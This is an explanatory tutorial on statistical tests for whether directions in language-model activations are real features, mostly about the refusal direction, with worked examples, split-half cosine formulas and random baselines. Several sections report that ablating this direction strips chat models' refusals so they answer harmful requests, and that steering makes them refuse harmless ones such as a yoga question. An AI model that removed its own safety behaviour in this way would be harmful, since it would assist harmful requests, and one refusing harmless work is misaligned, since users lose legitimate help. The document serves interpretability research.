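# How to test whether a direction in a language model's activations is a real feature

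## What a direction is and what would make it a real feature

Researchers often describe a concept in a language model as a direction, meaning a vector, usually scaled to length one, along which the model's activations (its internal numbers) shift when the concept is present. They have proposed directions for truth, sentiment and humour, among other concepts. The best known is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) linked to the way chat models decline harmful requests. To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. This gives a vector for any two sets of prompts, even if the vector doesn't correspond to anything the model computes with. Checking whether it does involves several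 questions that need different tests.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. It gives each token a starting vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta). A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the token itself and from the tokens before it, and the part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector:

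x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

new x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), an earlier post by the same group, gives a rough picture in which early layers hold little more than the individual tokens, middle layers build more abstract features, and late layers use those features to determine the output. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 activations, and a researcher has to decide which to read.

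A chat model receives the user's request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the request starts and ends and where the reply begins. The markers between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. Llama 3 has five of them, consisting of one that closes the user's turn, three for a header naming the assistant, and a double line break. Attention only runs backwards, so all of these tokens can draw on the complete request, and the model predicts the first token of its reply at the last one. Researchers count positions from the end of the prompt, so position −1 is the last token and, in Llama 3, position −5 is the marker that closes the user's turn.

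### A difference in means, worked by hand

With two numbers per activation instead of 4,096, the whole calculation fits on paper. The activations below are invented.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Explain how to forge a passport | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Plan a burglary | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Write a birthday email | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
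| Explain how to renew a passport | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Plan a picnic | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The mean activation is (4, 5) for the three harmful prompts and (1, 1) for the three harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows each activation's projection on that direction, which is the dot product of the two. For the burglary prompt, this is 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. The projection is above 5 for every harmful prompt and below 3 for every harmless one.

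Steering adds the vector to an activation while the model runs. The passport-renewal prompt moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6), in among the harmful prompts. Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction. If r̂ is the direction at length one,

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

and the burglary prompt goes from (5, 6) to (0.32, −0.24), whose projection is zero.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, which can mislead when one of the vectors is a raw activation. For example, the activation for the harmless passport-renewal prompt has a cosine of 0.98 with the direction, almost as high as those of the harmful prompts, but its projection is less than half of theirs.

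### How Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction

The current practice for refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who credit the subtraction to earlier work on other concepts. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful prompts from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Typical harmful prompts are requests for a computer virus or a phishing scheme, and typical harmless ones are requests for a Memorial Day speech or two benefits of going to college. They used another 32 prompts of each kind for validation and removed overlaps with the final test prompts.

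They then computed a difference in means at every layer and every post-instruction token. For Llama 3 8B, 5 tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidate vectors. To choose among them, they used a quick measure of refusal based on the first word of the reply. Each model opens its refusals with a small set of tokens (in Llama 3, the "I" of "I cannot"). If P is the total probability of those tokens, the refusal metric is log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not.

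Each candidate received three scores on the validation prompts. The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated, so a low value means the ablation suppresses refusal. The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts while the candidate is added. The third score measures the ablation's side effects as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the ablation. The selected candidate has the lowest bypass score among those from the first 80% of layers with an induce score above 0 and a divergence below 0.1. The layer limit excludes vectors so close to the output that ablating them might simply stop the model from producing the word "I".

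For Llama 3 8B, the rule picked the direction from position −5 at layer 12, which had a bypass score of −9.7 and an induce score of 7.7. Llama 3 70B passed more narrowly, with an induce score of 0.13. In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from position −1, and its layer ranged from about a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the network.

The final tests used fresh prompts. For ablation, the team removed the direction at all layers and token positions and ran each model on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to classify replies as safe or unsafe. The models refused nearly all the requests before ablation, but refusals fell and unsafe replies became common once the direction was removed. For steering, the team added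 the vector at the layer it came from, at every token position, on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

They concluded from these two results that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. But they call the paper an existence proof, and they concede that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name.

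The recipe is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reading activations at positions −1 and −5 respectively, but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. Later work disputes that a single direction is enough. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) find distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions.

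### Why the procedure always returns a direction

A difference in means is zero only when the two means agree in every coordinate, which practically never happens with thousands of real-valued coordinates, even when the prompts are split at random. Suppose a coin toss sorts the six prompts in the table into two new sets. The first contains the phishing email, the passport renewal and the picnic, and its mean is (2, 2.33). The second contains the forged passport, the burglary and the birthday email, and its mean is (3, 3.67). The difference is (1, 1.33), which scaled to length one is (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as before. The directions match because the second set happened to receive two harmful prompts and the first only one. Such an imbalance is ordinary, though the match is exact only because the numbers are convenient. The random split differs from the original in that the difference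 is a third as long and the projections of the two sets overlap.

In high dimensions, the projections of the two sets stop overlapping, at least for the prompts used to compute the averages. Suppose we randomly split 256 prompts of the same kind into two sets of n = 128, and suppose for simplicity that each of the d coordinates varies independently across prompts with standard deviation σ. Each coordinate of a set's mean then has variance σ²/n, so each coordinate of the difference between the means has variance 2σ²/n, and the expected squared length of the difference is 2dσ²/n. With d = 4,096, the length is about 8σ. This is also the gap between the two sets' average projections onto the difference direction, while single prompts vary around their set's average by only about σ. A meaningless direction therefore separates the two sets by about eight standard deviations, or 16 if each set has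 32 prompts. On new prompts the gap disappears. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which shrinks the effect, but a plot showing the training prompts in two separate clusters is still very weak evidence that the direction is a real feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem across the field. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard software found emotion-related activity in a dead salmon. The paper's language-model counterpart is an untrained copy of BERT, an older text model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment at the usual 5% level, without a correction for the number of tests. A simple probe (a classifier that takes activations as input) also reached nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation.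 Correcting for multiple tests removes false correlations of this kind. The paper considers cases harder when an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a randomized network.

### Five claims behind "real feature"

Someone who calls a direction a real feature may be claiming any of five things: that it separates the two prompt sets, that it reproduces on new prompts, that the separation is greater than chance and the way the direction was built would produce, that intervening with it changes the model's behaviour, or that this change is specific to the concept the direction is named after.

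Separation is the easiest to test. The researcher projects prompts left out of the averaging onto the direction and checks how well the scores tell the two sets apart. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from one set scores above a random prompt from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testing on new prompts rules out the shuffled-set illusion, but it would not catch the problem with the untrained BERT, where the probe did better than guessing even on sentences outside its training data. A probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers can use a control task that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, in which they assign random labels to words and see how well the probe learns them.

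A direction can separate the two sets without being reproducible. In the table, the horizontal axis (1, 0) separates harmful from harmless prompts without error, since the first coordinate is at least 3 for one set and at most 2 for the other. The vertical axis (0, 1) also separates them without error, yet the cosine between the two axes is 0. High accuracy on new prompts therefore doesn't show that a second team with its own prompts would find the same vector. To check this, the researcher estimates the direction twice from separate sets of prompts and takes the cosine between the two estimates, called the split-half cosine. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of 115,367 reasoning traces, separately tests whether the correctness of the reasoning can be read from the activations, whether the resulting directions are stable, and whether interventions along them improve the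 reasoning.

Suppose the two versions agree with a cosine of 0.6. To interpret that number, we need to compare it with the cosines that baseline directions give. Unrelated random vectors have some cosine by chance. The procedure can also put the same components into both directions regardless of the concept, such as the few axes along which all activations vary most, or a shared set of harmless prompts that both directions subtract. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of baseline: random vectors with no preferred orientation, random vectors confined to the eight axes of greatest variation, and vectors computed from the original matched pairs of prompts after randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. Flipping the signs keeps the prompts and the arithmetic and is meant to remove only the label. As with the coin toss above, such a vector can still lie close to the original direction,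 so a high cosine with it needs to be interpreted carefully.

The tests so far do not show whether a direction affects what the model does. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. The activations contain a direction that matches the answer the evidence supports, and it holds up against sham and random controls, yet it does not work as a switch for the model's yes-or-no answer. A claim about behaviour needs steering or ablation, along with the same interventions on control directions, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The direction under study survived the comparison, with shifts of +23.7 and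 −17.8 points relative to the random one at the lower strength. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that ablating the direction for one moral foundation harms text about that foundation more than text about the others, but adds that, without a random-direction control, this could be the generic effect of intervening on any stable direction. The two main tests of Arditi and colleagues also lack this control, since they compare each model under intervention with the same model left alone. Their direction is also the best of many candidates, so a fair control would have to be the best of as many.

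Specificity is the hardest of the five to establish, because a direction can pass all the other tests and still be mislabelled. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, while the gains from all three controls were near zero. Even so, the paper does not conclude that the vector is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

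In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) uses a small example to show how a score can be given the wrong name without anyone noticing. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. One score equals T, and another equals T + 0.5N. The second score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review, so both scores have a perfect AUROC, even though the second partly measures opinion of the food. Klein then built score functions from real activations, some of them by difference in means, using training reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among functions with statistically equivalent accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Most of the systematic shift went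 away when the two opinions were unrelated in the training data.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines steering vectors on a task in which the model labels pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction. The vector is the model's average activation when it succeeds minus its average activation when it fails. If the failures fall mostly under one label, the vector largely captures a preference for the other label. Steering with it can then raise accuracy without improving the model's reasoning.

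The most obvious alternative to refusal is that the direction represents harmfulness. The prompts that Arditi and colleagues use differ in whether the model refuses them, whether they ask for something harmful, and in topic, phrasing and source. Telling refusal from harmfulness requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. To score interventions, Joad and colleagues sort their test prompts into four pools by whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it, and the same pools would work here. If the direction represents refusal, projections onto it should be high for the harmless requests that the model refuses and low for the harmful ones that it answers. If it represents harmfulness, the pattern should reverse. A clear result would distinguish between these two readings but would not rule out topic, phrasing or any other difference that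 the test didn't control for.

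## Whether the same direction comes back on new prompts

A difference in means depends partly on the concept and partly on which prompts are in the two sets. The split-half cosine shows how much the choice of prompts affects the direction.

### The split-half cosine

Researchers first fix the model, the layer and the token. They randomly split the harmful prompts in half, do the same with the harmless prompts, compute a difference in means from each half, and take the cosine between the two resulting directions. They repeat this with new random splits, perhaps 200 times, and report the average and spread of the cosines. Near-copies of a prompt should go into the same half, as should both members of a matched pair, because otherwise the halves aren't separate samples.

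The value to expect depends on two quantities. Let m be the true mean difference, the one an unlimited supply of prompts would give, and let S be its squared length. An estimate from a limited number of prompts misses m by a random error. For the harmful set, the expected squared length of this error is V₁/n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmful prompts in the half and V₁ is the set's total variance (the variance of each coordinate across prompts, summed over all coordinates). The harmless set adds V₂/n₂, so the sampling noise is

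N = V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂

The two halves give the estimates m + e₁ and m + e₂. Since the errors e₁ and e₂ come from different prompts, their dot products with each other and with m average to zero. The dot product of the two estimates therefore averages S, while the squared length of each averages S + N. Dividing one by the other gives

split-half cosine ≈ S / (S + N)

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the same formula in different notation and traces it to early twentieth-century work by Charles Spearman and William Brown on measurement reliability. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but it was off by at most 0.0015 across eleven simulated settings. Every coordinate in those simulations had the same variance. If a few axes hold most of the variance, results from single splits vary more around the average.

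The formula requires an estimate of S. The squared length of the measured difference is too large because it averages S + N. The coin-toss split in the previous section is the extreme case, where the measured difference was about 8σ long even though the true S was zero. Varshney simulated activations with 2,048 coordinates and 256 prompts per set. When the true distance between the means was 3σ, the measured distance averaged 5.00σ, and when the true distance was only 0.5σ, it still averaged 4.03σ. Subtracting N from the squared length before taking the square root brought these averages to 2.99σ and 0.44σ. The average dot product between the differences measured on the two halves also estimates S, without requiring N.

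### With 32 prompts and with 512

Varshney also measured S for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model, using 256 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 256 harmless ones from Alpaca. Among the six layers measured, S was lowest at layer 12 (0.70V) and highest at layer 16 (2.45V), where V is the total variance of one set.

With 32 prompts per set, each half contains 16 of each kind, so N = V/16 + V/16 = 0.125V. At layer 12 the expected split-half cosine is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.125) = 0.85. With 512 prompts per set, each half contains 256 of each kind, so N falls to about 0.008V and the cosine rises to 0.99. The last row of the table is an invented contrast with a much smaller difference between the means.

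| Contrast | S | 32 prompts per set | 512 prompts per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, layer 12 | 0.70V | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Refusal, layer 16 | 2.45V | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Weak contrast (invented) | 0.01V | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The weak contrast has a definite true direction, but 32 prompts per set are far too few to find it. A low split-half cosine can therefore mean either that the two sets don't differ or that the sample is too small. Adding prompts distinguishes the two cases, because the cosine rises towards 1 if the sets truly differ and stays near 0 if they don't.

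A high split-half cosine is unsurprising for harmful and harmless prompts. Varshney used 256 prompts per set and measured split-half cosines between 0.979 and 0.994, all within 0.0008 of the values from the formula.

The split-half cosine also understates the reliability of the final direction, because researchers estimate that direction from all the prompts rather than half of them. If r is the split-half cosine, the expected cosine between two directions estimated from separate full-size samples is 2r / (1 + r). This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to a different measurement, the instability of models' answers when irrelevant context is added. For the 0.85 in the table, the formula gives 0.92.

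### When the samples overlap

Many published stability figures are higher than a split-half cosine would be, because they compare directions computed from overlapping sets of prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each dataset contains questions paired with one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun computed a reference direction from 500 of these answer pairs, then recomputed it from random subsets of the same 500. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

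Part of that agreement comes from the overlap. Even with no true difference, the direction from a subset of k pairs has an expected cosine of about √(k/K) with the direction from all K pairs, which is 0.55 for 150 out of 500. Under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.95 with the full-set direction corresponds to about 0.86 between directions from two separate samples of 150 pairs. The direction is still reproducible, but less precise than one would expect from the 0.95 figure.

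The bootstrap, which redraws prompts at random from one collection, has the same problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies it to 256 prompts from Arditi and colleagues. The refusal directions had bootstrap cosines above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. If each redraw is as large as the collection and can include a prompt more than once, the directions from two redraws have an expected cosine of about (S + N) / (S + 2N), where N is the noise for the whole collection. This is 0.5 even when S is zero. By this formula, a bootstrap cosine of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.67 between directions from two independent collections, so the Qwen3-8B result may be weaker than it looks.

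### Correcting a comparison between two directions

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between directions for different concepts. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of c. Errors make both estimates longer without adding anything, on average, to their dot product. If r₁ and r₂ are the split-half cosines of the two directions, converted to the sample sizes used in the comparison, then

observed cosine ≈ c × √(r₁ × r₂)

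The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is the highest agreement the researcher can expect, even if the true directions are identical. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the geometry of whole sets of concepts between models, gives the example of two measurements with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, whose expected agreement is at most 0.85. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses split-half cosines in the same way to judge how similar the directions for false negatives and false positives are.

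Dividing the observed cosine by the square root gives an estimate of c. Dividing by a small number magnifies noise, so *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* always reports the raw value next to the corrected one. It treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

The main assumption is that the two directions come from independent samples. If they share prompts, they share errors, and the observed cosine can exceed the supposed maximum. For example, in a study of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision), Varshney estimated the refusal direction from the same 89 prompts per set in a full-precision model and in an 8-bit copy. The cosine between the two was 0.9999, even though the split-half cosine within the 8-bit copy was only 0.983. For a 4-bit copy, the cosine with the original was 0.965, which was below the copy's own split-half cosine of 0.980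 by about three times the spread between splits. Shared prompts should have pushed the value up, so Varshney concludes that 4-bit quantization rotated the direction.

### Harmful and benign refusals under resampling

Joad and colleagues ran an unusually large set of stability checks on Gemma-2-9B-it, reading activations at layer 20 and position −2. They built a reference direction from 11,872 harmful requests that the model refused and 8,048 benign ones that it answered. They then computed a direction from each of 100 samples, with 32 prompts of each kind per sample. These directions had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90.

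The reference has almost no sampling noise of its own, so the noise in the small sample is all that lowers this cosine. Two small samples should then agree at about 0.96² = 0.92, which is also the value Joad and colleagues report for repeated estimates of this direction. (Their summary table gives 0.92 for the comparison with the reference as well, which would put two small samples at about 0.85.)

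They also resampled 32 prompts per set within single datasets and refusal categories, and found average cosines between 0.956 and 0.990. Some of these samples must share prompts. The hate-speech category, for example, has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14, which probably makes its average cosine of 0.989 too high.

Joad and colleagues also estimated a direction for benign refusals by contrasting harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. Repeated estimates of this direction agreed at 0.77, so it is noisier than the direction for harmful refusals but far from random. Its cosine with the harmful-refusal reference was only 0.10. This figure compares directions from two different contrasts, so it doesn't show a failure to reproduce. Noise explains very little of the gap, since correcting for it only raises the cosine to 0.10 / √(0.92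 × 0.77) = 0.12. They also found 0.12 when they averaged the repeated estimates of each direction before comparing the two.

The benign-refusal direction did much worse on prompts from another source. The team built a second reference from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. They used 23 benign refusals and 32 benign requests that the model answered. Benign-refusal directions from the original pool had a cosine of only 0.15 with this reference. The reference is small, but it can't be mostly noise, because harmful-refusal directions from the original pool had a cosine of 0.53 with it. Applying the correction to both numbers puts the true cosine between the two benign-refusal directions at roughly 0.3 or less, so the direction represents mostly different things in the two datasets.

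### A new dataset is a harder test than a new sample

Resampling one dataset tests whether it has enough prompts to give a stable direction. It doesn't show whether the direction depends on something all the prompts share, such as their source, style or typical length, because every resample shares it too.

The split-half cosine would not have exposed a mistake in Varshney's first run. Some Alpaca instructions refer to a passage in a separate field, and his code loaded only the instruction. The harmless set therefore included requests like "Summarize the given passage" with no passage, and the model often replied that it was sorry but nothing had been provided. His refusal detector counted 37.5% of the replies to harmless prompts as refusals, compared with 5% after he fixed the code. At layer 4, the malformed prompts increased the measured separation, and with 256 prompts per set the formula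 gives 0.986 for the faulty data and 0.980 for the repaired data.

Changing the dataset lowers the cosine between the old and new directions, and how much depends on how different the new prompts are. *RAS* (2026) builds refusal directions from five prompt sets and finds a mean cosine of 0.94 between them in layers 22 to 30 of a Llama model. *AnchorRep* (2026) builds its original direction from 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates on Llama-3-8B. The direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original when the number of prompts changes, or when the number or wording of the templates does.

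Switching to XSTest was a bigger change. Joad and colleagues built a reference direction for harmful refusal from 161 refused harmful prompts and 194 answered benign ones in XSTest. Directions from their original pool had a mean cosine of 0.70 with it, compared with 0.96 with the reference from their own pool. Resamples of the XSTest direction agree at a cosine of 0.986, so correcting for noise raises 0.70 only to about 0.73. The rest of the drop reflects a real difference between the datasets. One likely reason is that XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so subtracting their activations removes some of the signal from wording and subject matter that an ordinary harmless set leaves in.

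Changing the prompt format can change the direction even when the concept stays the same. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the final answer. These formats produced distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the directions steered the model about equally well on average. A direction that fails to reproduce across formats may therefore still be useful for steering, but it would be hard to defend as the model's only representation of that behaviour.

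### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues then asked whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. They defined 11 categories of requests from the benchmarks WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot and XSTest. Some categories cover unsafe requests, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. One covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they subtracted the mean activation on 32 benign prompts from the mean on 32 prompts that the model should not simply comply with.

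The cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a wide range around that.

| Pair of categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Crimes (SorryBench) and hate speech (SorryBench) | 0.92 |
| Safety (CoCoNot) and crimes (SorryBench) | 0.89 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported requests (both CoCoNot) | 0.80 |
| Safety (CoCoNot) and general safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.66 |
| Incomplete and humanizing requests (both CoCoNot) | 0.46 |
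| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) and general safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.13 |
| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) and over-refusal (XSTest) | −0.06 |

Sampling noise can't account for these differences. Even if overlap inflated the resampling figures and the true value for each category were only 0.90, correcting a cosine of 0.50 for noise would raise it to just 0.56. The directions differ, at least at this layer and token.

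It is less certain that the directions differ because the refusals differ. The directions for the two general safety categories, from CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, have a cosine of only 0.66, although the categories nominally cover the same thing. A cosine of 0.6 between directions for two categories from different benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model treats those categories differently. But the benchmarks alone don't explain the pattern. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to all four SorryBench directions (0.81 to 0.89) than to any other CoCoNot direction (0.55 to 0.72), and the clustering separates unsafe requests from incomplete or unsupported ones.

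Subject matter is another possible explanation. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every non-compliant prompt, without showing it the category, and grouped the labels into 18 domains. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten. They conclude that subject matter alone can't explain the geometry. The overlap rules out a one-to-one match between category and topic, but the proportions of topics still vary between categories, and those proportions affect a difference in means.

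Ten of the 11 directions also use benign prompts from the same pool as the baseline to subtract, which can raise the cosines between them regardless of the kind of refusal. Distinct directions can also have similar effects, since adding any of the 11 to Gemma-2-9B-it's activations made the model refuse more.

### Batching, padding and prompt pairing

The direction can change depending on how the software runs the prompts, even if the prompts themselves stay the same. Researchers usually run prompts in batches, adding padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, a small replication of the work by Arditi and colleagues, compares directions computed from padded batches with those from prompts run one at a time. The cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.95 in layers 1 to 6, fell to between 0.69 and 0.81 in layers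 7 to 10, and was about 0.99 from layer 15 until a slight dip at the last layer.

Sampling noise can't explain the dip in layers 7 to 10 if both runs used the same prompts. Padding shouldn't matter either, apart from rounding, if the model ignores the padding tokens and numbers the real ones correctly. So a cosine of 0.69 looks more like a problem in the code than a fact about refusal. Batching made little difference to the direction in layers 14 to 16, which suppressed refusal best in this model. The replication covers one small, old model, so the affected layers may well differ in others. Checking for the problem only requires running a few dozen prompts with and without batching and comparing the activations.

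The same replication also tests whether it matters how harmful and harmless prompts are paired. Its author worried that subtracting a prompt about learning a language from one about hacking a government database would mix refusal with unrelated content, so he or she generated 1,000 pairs that differ mainly in intent. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about causing a severe allergic reaction through someone's meal, and the harmless one is about accommodating a guest with severe allergies. At layer 14 and full ablation strength, the pairing made little difference to compliance, which was 0.894 with matched pairs and 0.896 with random ones, though replies were slightly less coherent with random pairs (0.948 against 0.968). The best compliance score after ablation was lower with random pairs (0.896 against 0.912), but those two scores come from different layers and ablation strengths.

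Pairing doesn't affect a difference in means if the prompts stay the same, because the average of the pair differences always equals the difference between the two averages. But writing a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt gives both sets similar topics and phrasing, which removes much of that content from the true difference m. It can also reduce the sampling noise, because variation that both members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction. N is then the total variance of the pair differences divided by the number of pairs, and the formula holds only if the split-half procedure keeps each pair in one half.

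## How large a cosine random directions produce

Sampling noise limits how high the cosine between two related directions can be. Interpreting an observed cosine also requires knowing what cosine to expect between two unrelated directions. The simplest reference is the isotropic baseline, which uses random directions drawn so that every orientation is equally likely. A researcher can generate one by drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where d is the number of coordinates in an activation, and dividing the resulting vector by its length.

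### Mean and standard deviation

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, derives the typical cosine from symmetry. Let u and v be two directions of length one, with v random. Rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate until u = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the dot product u · v = v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has an expected value of 1/d. Since v₁ is as likely to be negative as positive, its mean is 0. Its standard deviation is therefore

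√(1/d) = 1/√d

Only v has to be random. The argument works for any u, including the refusal direction.

| Coordinates (d) | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range containing 99% of random cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.022 | ±0.057 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | ±0.040 |
| 5,120 | 0.014 | ±0.036 |

Even modest differences in model width change how large a cosine random directions produce. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the baseline next to its cosines, which is good practice, and treats any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. That is correct for 4,096 coordinates, where three standard deviations are 0.047, but not for its narrowest model, which has 2,560 coordinates and a three-standard-deviation threshold of 0.059.

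### The exact distribution

The probability density of the cosine t between a fixed direction and a random one is

f(t) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)) × (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2)

for t between −1 and 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the whole factor in front only makes the total probability equal 1.

*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains the shape by slicing a sphere. All directions that have cosine t with u lie on a slice at distance t from the centre. The slice is a sphere with one dimension fewer and a radius of √(1 − t²), so its area is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d − 2)/2). The surface of the original sphere slopes relative to u, which adds a factor of (1 − t²)^(−1/2) and gives the exponent in the formula. With thousands of dimensions, this exponent is so large that even a slightly smaller radius means a far smaller area. Nearly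 all directions are therefore nearly perpendicular to u.

When t is small, (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2) is close to e^(−dt²/2), which is the shape of a normal distribution with variance 1/d. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) finds that the normal approximation to the angle is already close in five dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it is accurate enough for almost any purpose, although it overstates the probability of extreme cosines (by about 10% at 6.4 standard deviations).

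In two dimensions, by contrast, every angle is equally likely, so a random direction has a cosine above 0.98 or below −0.98 with a given direction about 13% of the time. The cosine of 0.98 in the first section's hand-worked example is therefore unremarkable, but it would be practically impossible to get by chance in a real model.

### A cosine can be far from chance and still small

At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is 0.1 / 0.0156 = 6.4 standard deviations from zero. A random direction gets that far from zero, on either side, about once in 7 billion draws. But if a and b are directions with a cosine of 0.1, then

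a = 0.1 b + 0.995 c

where c is a direction at right angles to b. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.01 and 0.99, so b accounts for only 1% of a's squared length. To account for half of it, the cosine would have to be 0.71.

The share of squared length is the square of the cosine and doesn't depend on d, whereas the number of standard deviations for a given cosine grows with √d. In the 384-dimensional text embeddings that Kopteva studies, a cosine of 0.1 is 2 standard deviations from zero and corresponds to a 1% share. A paper should therefore report the cosine along with any test of whether it exceeds chance.

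Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, report a cosine of 0.100 between a direction for a compliant persona and one for the default assistant character in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They correctly describe such pairs as both approximately orthogonal and more than noise.

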